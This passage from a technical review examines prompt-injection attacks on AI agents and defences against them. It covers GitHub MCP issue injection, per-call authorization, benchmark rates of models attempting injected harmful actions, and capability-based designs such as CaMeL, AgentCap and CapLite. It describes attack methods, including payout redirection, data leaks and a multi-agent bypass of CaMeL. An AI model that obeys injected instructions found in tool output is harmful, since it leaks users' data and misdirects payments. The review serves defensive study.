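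GitHub has since taken several measures. In August 2025, its remote MCP server began scanning tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets and blocking them by default (GitHub, 2025). This can catch a password in a pull request, but not private information such as a salary.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and hidden text in code blocks before passing issues to a model. The Pacman issue was written in ordinary sentences, so this filter probably would not have stopped it. The same announcement introduced a setting for enabling tools one by one. GitHub presents it mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but an agent without a tool for writing to the public repository could not have published the data there.

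The most relevant measure is lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it withholds text by people without push access (permission to change the code). Requesting an outsider's issue returns an error, and the results omit outsiders' comments. Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, but an agent that uses it cannot read bug reports from strangers, which are a main reason for having a public issue list.

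Lockdown mode then turned out to have a flaw of its own. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, in NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), describes what happened when one server handled several users over HTTP. The server created a single cache for its access checks with the first user's credentials and used it for everyone who came later. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces GitHub's advisory, which lists the consequences:

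- The server compared every later user's name with the first user's identity.
- It judged who had push access by what the first user could see, so it could accept an outsider's text as trusted.
- If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everybody until someone restarted the server.

GitHub's defence against text from outsiders failed because it used one user's credentials for another user's request, which is an older mistake. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.2, and each request must now build its own cache under the requesting user's credentials (pkg.go.dev, 2026). The advisory rates the severity as medium.

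The original attack has also recurred in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an outsider could get data from an organization's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones.

### Exposed tools and authorized calls

If a model will sometimes produce an improper call, much depends on how the surrounding software handles it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three sets of software for building agents and distinguishes two controls. Capability gating determines which tools the agent has. ("Capability" here means an ability, not the unforgeable reference that Hardy recommended.) Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its actual values, may go ahead. Checking a call against the tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs, can catch a malformed account number but not a well-formed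 one that belongs to the attacker.

| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the values have the right form | Whether the values are allowed. Human approval is an optional addition |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Whether the values are allowed. Human approval happens only if the tool's author builds it in |
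| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the Stripe key | Whether the amount, customer, payment, price, quantity or redirect address is allowed |

None of the three had a per-call check that was on by default and refused any call it could not approve. To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic hard-coded a model's output as a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and passed it to LangChain's normal dispatch code, which made the change in a simulated payment system. A companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result.

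The audit used public source code at stated versions, so others can repeat it. It covered three products and involved no attacks on live services. Mellafe Zuvic claims no vulnerability in any of the products, and he did not examine the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server. He found that developers have to add the check themselves, and those who do are not exposed in this way.

### How often models attempt such calls

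The missing check does harm only if models produce unauthorized calls. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark, 27 models received injected text that presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which a firm might choose for large volumes of work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

Individual models varied widely around the means, from GPT-4o mini, which attempted the action every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. The wording of the attack also mattered. In separate runs, Mistral Large attempted the harmful action at a rate of 0.027 when the injected request was crude and 0.459 when it looked like part of the task. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000. A firm that tests its agent only with crude attacks can therefore seriously underestimate the risk. However, for Latam-GPT,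 a Latin American model, the better disguise raised the rate in English from 0.320 to 0.520 but lowered it in Spanish from 0.240 to 0.040, a difference that Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to explain.

These rates count attempts in a sandbox with simulated tools. An attempt becomes a breach only if the agent's credential permits the action and no later check blocks it. The paired runs in the wording comparison use one author's collection of single-turn scenarios and one way of delivering the text. The comparison between the two groups of models has no confidence interval, and Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by price and suitability for high-volume use. The figures are good evidence that the choice of model changes the risk, but 0.189 is not an estimate of the chance that an attack on a particular firm's agent will succeed.

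### The ScopeGate check

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a small program called ScopeGate, which receives each call that a model proposes and either allows or refuses it before the tool runs. The program contains no language model. It compares the call with a policy that the operator has written:

1. The tool must be in the policy.
2. Each restricted value must be on its list of permitted values. For the payout tool, the list contains only the merchant's verified account.
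3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, a call with side effects must have an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request. The key has to come from the trusted context and not from the model.
5. ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

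The model must have no influence on the policy, even indirectly. If it could add accounts to the list, text that made it change the payout account in a call could also make it add that account to the list. A merchant who really changes banks therefore needs a person to update the policy, which is inconvenient but gives someone a chance to notice fraud.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
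| Fixed bypass attempts, such as altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong data types and odd numbers | 0 of 48 allowed | One author wrote both the check and the attempts |
| A GLM-5.2 model that received the reasons for each refusal over 40 rounds | 0 of 29 unauthorized calls allowed | One attacking model with a short budget (nine other rounds gave malformed calls and two gave harmless ones) |
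| Harmless calls from two models | 0 of 10 refused | Very few calls |
| A Latam-GPT payment agent that attempted an unauthorized payout in every trial | 10 of 10 refused | One scenario |

The fixed attempts did expose a bug in an earlier version. The value NaN ("not a number") got past the ceiling because ScopeGate rejected only amounts above the limit, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. ScopeGate now accepts an amount only if it is within the range, so it rejects NaN.

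The zeros in the first two rows are expected from an exact comparison with a short list, because an attacker's wording cannot change the result. Krakauer and Schaad classify controls partly by whether a developer can write a unit test that proves the control works, and whether an attacker can get around it without exploiting a bug. A list of permitted accounts does well on both criteria, whereas a filter for suspicious wording does not. The ten harmless calls are much weaker evidence about everyday use. If ScopeGate wrongly refused one proper call in five, all ten would still get through about 11% of the time.

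### What a check on each call leaves open

In ScopeGate's test cases, the attacker's account is not on the list. In Ana's case the attacker is the supplier, with whom her department corresponds every week, so any sensible list of permitted recipients would include its address. Ana is also entitled to read all 100 invoices. A policy that lists permitted recipients and invoices would allow all 101 calls, because it checks whether the values are permitted, not whose text led to them.

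The published procedure does not check the user either, since it takes only the idempotency key from the trusted context. If Ana and Ben share a connector, the operator has to load a separate policy for each of them. Otherwise, invoice 7-031 will be on the list when Ben requests it.

Each call is also checked separately. If the limit is €500 per refund, an injected text could lead to 40 refunds of €500 to a verified account, each within the limit, for a total of €20,000. The review describes the same weakness for information, where individually permitted reads can together reveal knowledge that nobody meant to share.

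It suggests that an agent that has read untrusted text should lose its permission to write for the rest of the session unless someone grants it again. Ana would then see one prompt before the message goes out, showing the supplier's address and the 100 attachments, and she would probably refuse. The designers would have to decide what counts as untrusted. If every incoming email does, Ana will see the prompt many times a day.

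Such a check needs to know what the agent has read, and that depends on where it runs. Mellafe Zuvic proposes three places for ScopeGate (inside the application, in a proxy on the same machine, or in a central gateway) and tested only the first. In his view the place makes no difference to security as long as every call with side effects passes through the check and the policy stays out of the model's reach. That holds for lists of permitted values, but a check on the origin of a call needs more information. The review compares six places, applied here to Ana's case:

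| Place of the check | What it can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and the values | Control over calls that take another route |
| In the agent's runtime | The steps so far, including the supplier's message | Any hold on agents built with other software |
| In a wrapper around one tool | The tool and its values | What Ana asked for, and the tool's hidden side effects |
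| In an MCP server or gateway | The record, the operation and the token's claims | Whether the supplier's text led to the call |
| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, network connections and processes | Whether a permitted email serves Ana's purpose |
| In the accounting or mail system | The record and the rights attached to the credential | Often everything about the call except the credential |

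A gateway can therefore enforce a decision for many agents, but the decision depends on which outside text the model had read, and the gateway usually lacks that information. The runtime could supply it in a label on each call. The gateway would then have to trust the runtime, which is ordinary software that engineers can test, but it would not have to trust the model. The research system CaMeL goes further and fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request alone.

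Later tests of per-call authorization on newer models are hard to find. The nearest, *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), studies a different attacker, an MCP server that gives harmless replies for a set number of calls and then begins to return harmful ones, so that a test before installation finds nothing wrong. Across commercial and open-weight models, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. The paper's defence, which compares each reply with the server's earlier behaviour, reduced that to 42.7%.

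Their attacker controls a whole server, while Ana's supplier controls only the text of one message, so the rates do not apply to her case. Checking each call would also help with only some of these attacks. Five of the nine types aim only to disrupt, for instance by reporting an available item as out of stock. The agent then gives its user a false answer without making any improper call, so ScopeGate would have nothing to refuse.

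## Requests that carry their own permission

ScopeGate checks each call against a policy, but the deputy behind it keeps a permission that covers far more than any one call. Hardy's remedy is to remove that permission. The requester instead passes the deputy a capability, which both names one resource and grants the right to use it, and the deputy uses only that capability to carry out the request.

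### The compiler with two capabilities

In the capability design that Hardy describes, a compilation works as follows:

1. The engineers who install the compiler give it a capability to write to STAT, and no license for the rest of SYSX.
2. The user who starts the compiler passes it a capability to the file where she wants the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the statistics through its own capability and the debugging output through the user's.

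To destroy BILL, a user now has to pass the compiler a capability for that file, and she has none. Typing the file's name doesn't work because the compiler no longer opens files by name. She cannot pass a capability for STAT either, although the compiler writes to that file on every run. An access list could not separate those two cases, as Gallo's theorem shows.

At Tymshare, the operating system searched *U* ∪ *L* for any right that fitted the request. With capabilities, it has nothing to search because each request carries its own permission. The compiler still has to use each capability in the right place, and a programmer who mixed up two variables could send debugging output to STAT. But if the programmer forgets the user's capability, the compiler has no file to write to, whereas forgetting to switch authorities would presumably have given it both by default.

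In KeyKOS, a user can get a capability by looking up a name in a directory, but only if she already has a capability for that directory. Unix does something similar when a user redirects a program's output on the command line. The shell opens the file with her rights and gives the program an open file descriptor. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. The main difference is that an access list controls the socket through which one process passes a descriptor to another.

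Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. He reports that his company's capability systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems, because one mechanism handled both naming and protection. He gives no measurements, and he worked for the firm behind KeyKOS.

### How capabilities differ from access lists

Textbooks often present access control lists and capabilities as two views of one table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access control list is a column and a program's list of capabilities is a row, so the two seem to contain the same information.

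Miller and colleagues object that the table is a snapshot and omits the rules for changing it. It also hides the direction of the references. An access list points from the resource to its users, which is why requests need separate names such as invoice numbers. A capability points from the requester to the resource, so it can serve as the name. They compare the models on seven properties, five of which bear most directly on deputies:

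| Property | What it does for a deputy | Access lists | Capabilities as copyable keys | Capabilities as object references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation without authority | A caller cannot name what she may not use | no | no | yes |
| No ambient authority | The deputy chooses which permission it uses | no | yes | yes |
| Programs can create new principals | Each running task can have its own permissions | no, in practice | yes | yes |
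| Resources can themselves hold permissions | Someone can put a revocable intermediary in front of a resource | unspecified | no | yes |
| Passing a permission requires access to the recipient | Permissions cannot spread to arbitrary parties | unspecified | no | yes |

They consider the confused deputy problem hopeless in systems with ambient authority, and best handled in systems where naming a resource always conveys the right to use it. Such systems have no ambient authority, because a requester who must hand over the permission has also chosen it.

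An ordinary OAuth access token resembles a key. A token with the scope "invoices.read" does not name invoice 7-031, so the request must give the invoice number separately. Miller and colleagues discuss SPKI, a standard that comes closer to joining name and permission because its signed certificates contain the resource's name. But the name is readable, so a caller can copy it and leave out the certificate. Miller and colleagues think a deputy can still be safe if each certificate arrives with the request it serves and the deputy labels the certificates it holds. However, SPKI has no built-in way to tie a certificate to a particular message.

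A capability can be revoked if it goes through an intermediary, which is how Miller and colleagues answer the common objection that nobody can take one back. Alice gives Ben a capability to a small forwarding program rather than to the file itself, and keeps control of that program. When she switches it off, Ben's capability stops working, and so does any copy he passed on.

Another objection, that capabilities spread without limit, applies to keys but not to object references, because the operating system can keep references apart from ordinary data and control where each may go. A web service usually receives its tokens as strings, which anyone can copy into an email or a log, so connectors that use capabilities over the web lose part of the protection that KeyKOS offered.

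### What capabilities cannot prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested the claim that capabilities solve the problem. They designed a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and principals are ranked. Code may write to a location only if its rank is at least the owner's. They compared access-control rules, which check every write, with capability rules, which stop code from ever obtaining a reference that it may not write to. They proved that the access-control rules permit everything the capability rules permit, and more, so the two are not equivalent.

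To define an attack, they leave a gap in a program, which the attacker fills with code of her choice. Let *v*(*c*) be the final content of a protected location when the attacker supplies code *c*. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every protected location, at least one of these holds:

- *v*(*c*′) = *v*(*c*) for any other code *c*′, so the attacker has no influence on the content.
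- The attacker could have put *v*(*c*) there directly, with her own rights, so she did not need a deputy.

The compiler without capabilities fails on both counts, because the user determined what ended up in BILL and could not have written it herself. The capability rules stop this attack. But they do not stop the following one:

```
attacker:   amount := 42
connector:  ledger := amount
```

The attacker may write to `amount` but not to `ledger`. The connector has its own capability to `ledger`, which its programmer put there. Nobody has passed a forbidden reference, so the capability rules let the program run, and the ledger ends up containing 42. With 41 in the attacker's line it would have contained 41, so she controls the content of a location that she cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues compare this with an attacker who sends database commands through a web server. In a variant, the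 attacker does not even supply the value:

```
attacker:   urgent := true
connector:  if urgent then ledger := 41 else ledger := 42
```

In Hardy's story the attacker designates the target explicitly by naming BILL, whereas here the attacker designates it implicitly by influencing how the deputy uses a capability it already has. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all attacks if neither the privileged code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a protected location. They concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The restriction would exclude Hardy's repaired compiler, which needs its capability to STAT.

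Whether the ledger program is an attack depends on what the connector is for. If the connector is meant to record the amounts people send, it is doing its job. Rajani and colleagues provide for this with endorsement, a mark a programmer puts on a section of code to declare that it acts for the attacker on purpose. Their example is a compiler that charges by the size of the source file, so the user legitimately influences the billing record. Endorsement serves the same purpose as Gallo's entitlements but is less precise, because it exempts a whole section of code. An endorsed section that copies any amount into the ledger passes the test even if the amount is absurd.

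### Tracking where values came from

Rajani and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from the access-control rules and labels every value with the lowest rank among the owners of all locations that contributed to it. Code outside endorsed sections may not write a value with a low label to a location with a high-ranking owner.

In the version with less overhead, labels follow only copying. The value of `amount` gets the attacker's rank, so the connector cannot write it to the ledger. The variant with `urgent` still succeeds, because 41 and 42 both come from the connector's own code. The full version also labels the program's current position, so everything inside a branch that depends on `urgent` counts as influenced by the attacker, and the write fails. Rajani and colleagues proved that full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, without restrictions on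 the code or the initial memory.

Full tracking also stops harmless programs, such as one that copies a low-ranked location to a higher-ranked one with no attacker involved. It does so because it enforces information-flow integrity, the stricter property that nothing low-ranked may influence anything high-ranked. Rajani and colleagues proved that a program with this property is free from confused deputy attacks. The converse fails because integrity compares runs that start with different memory contents, whereas their definition of an attack varies only the attacker's code.

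The definition covers only writes, and the language lets any code read through any read reference it has. The theorems therefore do not apply to Ben's request for invoice 7-031, which is a read, but they do apply to a connector that also records payments.

### The invoice connector with capability tokens

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a capability in a form that web services can exchange. It is a signed data structure that names the agent, the authority that grants the access, the target resource and the limits on use. The invoice connector could work with such tokens as follows:

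1. Each morning, the accounting system gives Ana's chat client a capability token to read folder 7.
2. When Ana selects invoice 7-031, her client derives a narrower token from it, which allows reading that invoice for five minutes.
3. The client sends the narrower token to the connector as part of the request. A separate access token, with the connector as its audience, proves that the client may use the connector.
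4. The connector presents the capability token to the accounting system, which checks it and returns the invoice.

Step 2 needs a token that its holder can restrict but not extend. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points to macaroons, credentials with attached conditions that can only reduce what the bearer may do.

If Ben types 7-031, he supplies a number without a token, and the connector has no permission of its own, so the request fails. The connector can read one of the 4,000 invoices while it serves Ana and none between requests. With a delegated token, it could have read all 100 invoices in her folder.

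The accounting system would have to change in several ways:

- It has to grant access because of the capability token and disregard any permissions that the connector's own account has.
- It has to understand the token's limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the resource, the operation, bounds on values, the expiry time, whether the holder may pass the token on, and any approval required.
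- It has to issue the tokens or trust someone else to do so, which means that somebody still decides that Ana gets folder 7. The knowledge of departments moves to the morning's issue. If Ana changes departments at noon, she keeps her old folder until the token expires or someone revokes it.
- Its internal tools have to respect the token too. If a report function opens every folder under a general account, a narrow token at the entrance does not limit it.

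The connector must also keep each capability token with its request. If it stores tokens and looks them up by invoice number, it will find Ana's token when Ben requests invoice 7-031. Discarding each token after use prevents this.

Suppose the connector, like the ledger program, also uses its own capability to enter payments in a ledger, and Ben supplies the amount. A provenance rule would label the amount as Ben's and keep it out of the ledger until an accountant approved it. A capability token issued to Ben for payments up to €500 would also limit the damage, but it would not show whether €480 was the right amount.

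### Targets that use access lists

Most target services check access lists and do not recognize capability tokens. A firm can imitate capability-based access by placing a small gatekeeper service in front of the accounting system. The gatekeeper holds the service account, accepts only capability tokens and translates each into an ordinary request that names the resource.

The gatekeeper is then a deputy with access to all 4,000 invoices. This is still an improvement, since the connector has no access of its own and the firm has one short program to examine instead of a check in every command. But the imitation fails if anyone can use the service account by another route, as users of the older Power Apps connections could. It also fails if the gatekeeper and the accounting system interpret the same name differently, which was the flaw in AppSync. The accounting log still lists the service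 account as the reader of every invoice.

Hardy warned about such combinations. Some systems, he wrote, had added capabilities to older mechanisms and sometimes got more of the combined disadvantages than of the combined advantages. He named no examples, but one way for this to happen is easy to construct. Let *T* be the set of invoices that the tokens in a request cover, and *S* the set that the service account can read. For the sake of older chat clients that send no tokens, a developer lets the gatekeeper fall back on the service account. It then returns an invoice *r* if

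*r* ∈ *T* ∪ *S*,

and since *S* contains everything, the tokens no longer restrict anyone. This is the Tymshare rule again. A safe gatekeeper requires *r* ∈ *T* and has no fallback.

Hardy's answer was to make capabilities the foundation and build directories and other familiar facilities on top. A firm that rents its accounting system cannot rebuild it that way, but it can still limit access lists to the issuing of tokens and keep them out of the decision on each request.

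### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied related ideas to AI agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Their system, CaMeL, extends a pattern that Willison had proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that calls the necessary tools.
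2. An interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never reads what the tools return.
3. Where the program has to extract something from outside text, such as an email address, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which values came from which sources. Before each tool call it checks a policy, for example that an email may go only to a trusted recipient, and it can ask the user when the policy does not settle the matter.

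The "capabilities" in CaMeL are tags attached to values. They record where a value came from and who may read it, so they are closer to the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues than to Hardy's references.

When Ana asks for a summary of the supplier's message, the program might be:

```python
message = get_latest_message(sender="supplier")
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarize [message]", output_schema=str)
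show(summary)
```

The supplier's paragraph can distort the summary, but it cannot make the assistant fetch 100 invoices, because the program contains no such call and the model that wrote the program never saw the paragraph. Ana grants permission through her request, along with whoever wrote the policies. A policy can also cover what ScopeGate's lists left open. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against emailing private data to anyone not authorized to read it. That rule would block emailing the invoices to the supplier, even though the supplier is an approved correspondent.

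Outside text can still determine which of the program's existing actions run. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to email invoice 7-031 if the supplier requests a copy. The supplier then decides whether the email goes out. `urgent` had the same influence in the ledger program.

The protection can also fail when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents under CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not change the programs that the coordinating and database agents wrote. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the message as a request from its user and added the email to its program. The researchers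 proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted tool has this weakness. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They measured the effect using AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, which they adapted to several agents. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures reflect only the separation of planning from outside text. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which reflects the age of the attacks more than the model's security.

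The loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. On 112 industrial maintenance and operations tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In *CapLite* (2026), Xu, Liu and Nakayama reran CaMeL with its original code and policies on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without a defence. But the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks instead of 59.4% and used more than three times as many tokens.

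These losses all occur because the privileged model has to write a complete program before it sees any data, so it needs to know the exact form of every tool's reply in advance. Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a working program in 68% of Xu and colleagues' runs. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than lighter defences. In addition, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is otherwise enthusiastic and admits that he is partial to a design based on his own, but he worries that users will approve every prompt out of fatigue.

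### AgentCap

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, let the model choose its actions freely and check each one. An administrator writes a policy in advance. One of its entries allows transfers from a bank account for the purposes "pay bill" or "send payment", but only after the agent has looked up the balance. For each call, the following happens:

1. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, which it picks from a fixed list.
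2. A policy engine checks that the purpose is permitted, that the agent already has the prerequisite permissions and that it holds none that the policy forbids in combination with this one.
3. The engine checks the arguments that the policy marks as sensitive, such as the payee. It refuses a value that appears only in untrusted text.
4. If everything passes, the engine issues a signed capability token for this action, resource and session. In the bank example it is valid for 30 seconds and one use.
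5. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

An agent can pass a token to another agent only if the token's budget and lifetime stay the same or shrink. The engine also keeps a trust score for every agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each refusal or other anomaly. After three consecutive anomalies, the score is 0.27 and the engine withdraws all the agent's permissions.

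Despite the name, this differs from Hardy's remedy because Ana hands over no permission. The policy's author grants the permission, the engine issues a token when the model asks, and the gateway checks the token, so the accounting system never needs to recognize it. The token is proof that a check took place, and the protection depends on that check. Text that the model reads can make it ask for a token and declare a false purpose from the permitted list, but the text cannot change the policy or be the only source of a sensitive value.

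Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injections:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Loss on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
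| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The cost is much lower than CaMeL's in the other studies, though the models differ. Each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions and froze them before testing. This makes the test against attacks fair, but a firm has no list of everything its employees will ask for.

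The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o show where the grant is weak. Some targeted only the text of the model's answer, not a tool call. Others exploited gaps in the policy, which had not marked an attacker-supplied argument as sensitive or had not labelled the field carrying the harmful value as untrusted. Enforcement worked as designed in those attacks.

If the policy marks email recipients as sensitive and Ana asks only for a summary of the latest message, the engine refuses the email because the supplier's address appears only in untrusted text. If she typed the address in her request, it counts as trusted and the email passes that check. A rule that no session may have permission both to read invoices and to send outside email would stop the leak, but it would also stop her from sending a supplier its own invoice.

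### Letting the model write its own grant

Some systems avoid the work of writing policies by having the agent's own model do it. Progent, which Xu and colleagues also tested, has the model write a policy based on the user's request and lets the model update it after each tool call, when it may already have read the attacker's text. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, 676 times in all. Larger models of the same family did worse because they followed injected instructions more often and their policies did not offset this.

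Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, derives the grant from the user's words by fixed rules. A model plans every write before it reads any tool's output. Ordinary code then permits a write only if every value that determines whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. The agents completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. When a necessary value appears only in a document, CapLite asks the user to confirm it, which counted as a failure in the tests.

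| Design | Who grants the permission | Can text that the model reads change the grant? | What the text can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request, and whoever writes the policies | Not within one agent, but possibly when one agent instructs another | Values, within the policies, and the choice among planned actions |
| AgentCap | The policy's author | No, but it can trigger requests for tokens | Arguments and fields that the policy leaves unmarked |
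| Progent | The agent's own model | Yes | The policy itself |
| CapLite | The user's words, through fixed rules | Not for writes | Which data the agent reads, dates and the text of messages |

CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message because no fixed rule can determine what a letter should contain. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to check some invoices and send a reply to the supplier's address, which she types. CapLite commits to one email to that address, and the supplier's paragraph can neither add another nor change the recipient. But the paragraph can influence which invoices the assistant reads and what it writes in the reply, so the competitors' prices can still reach the supplier in the email Ana requested. A CaMeL policy on who may read invoice data would block that email, but someone would have to write the policy first.
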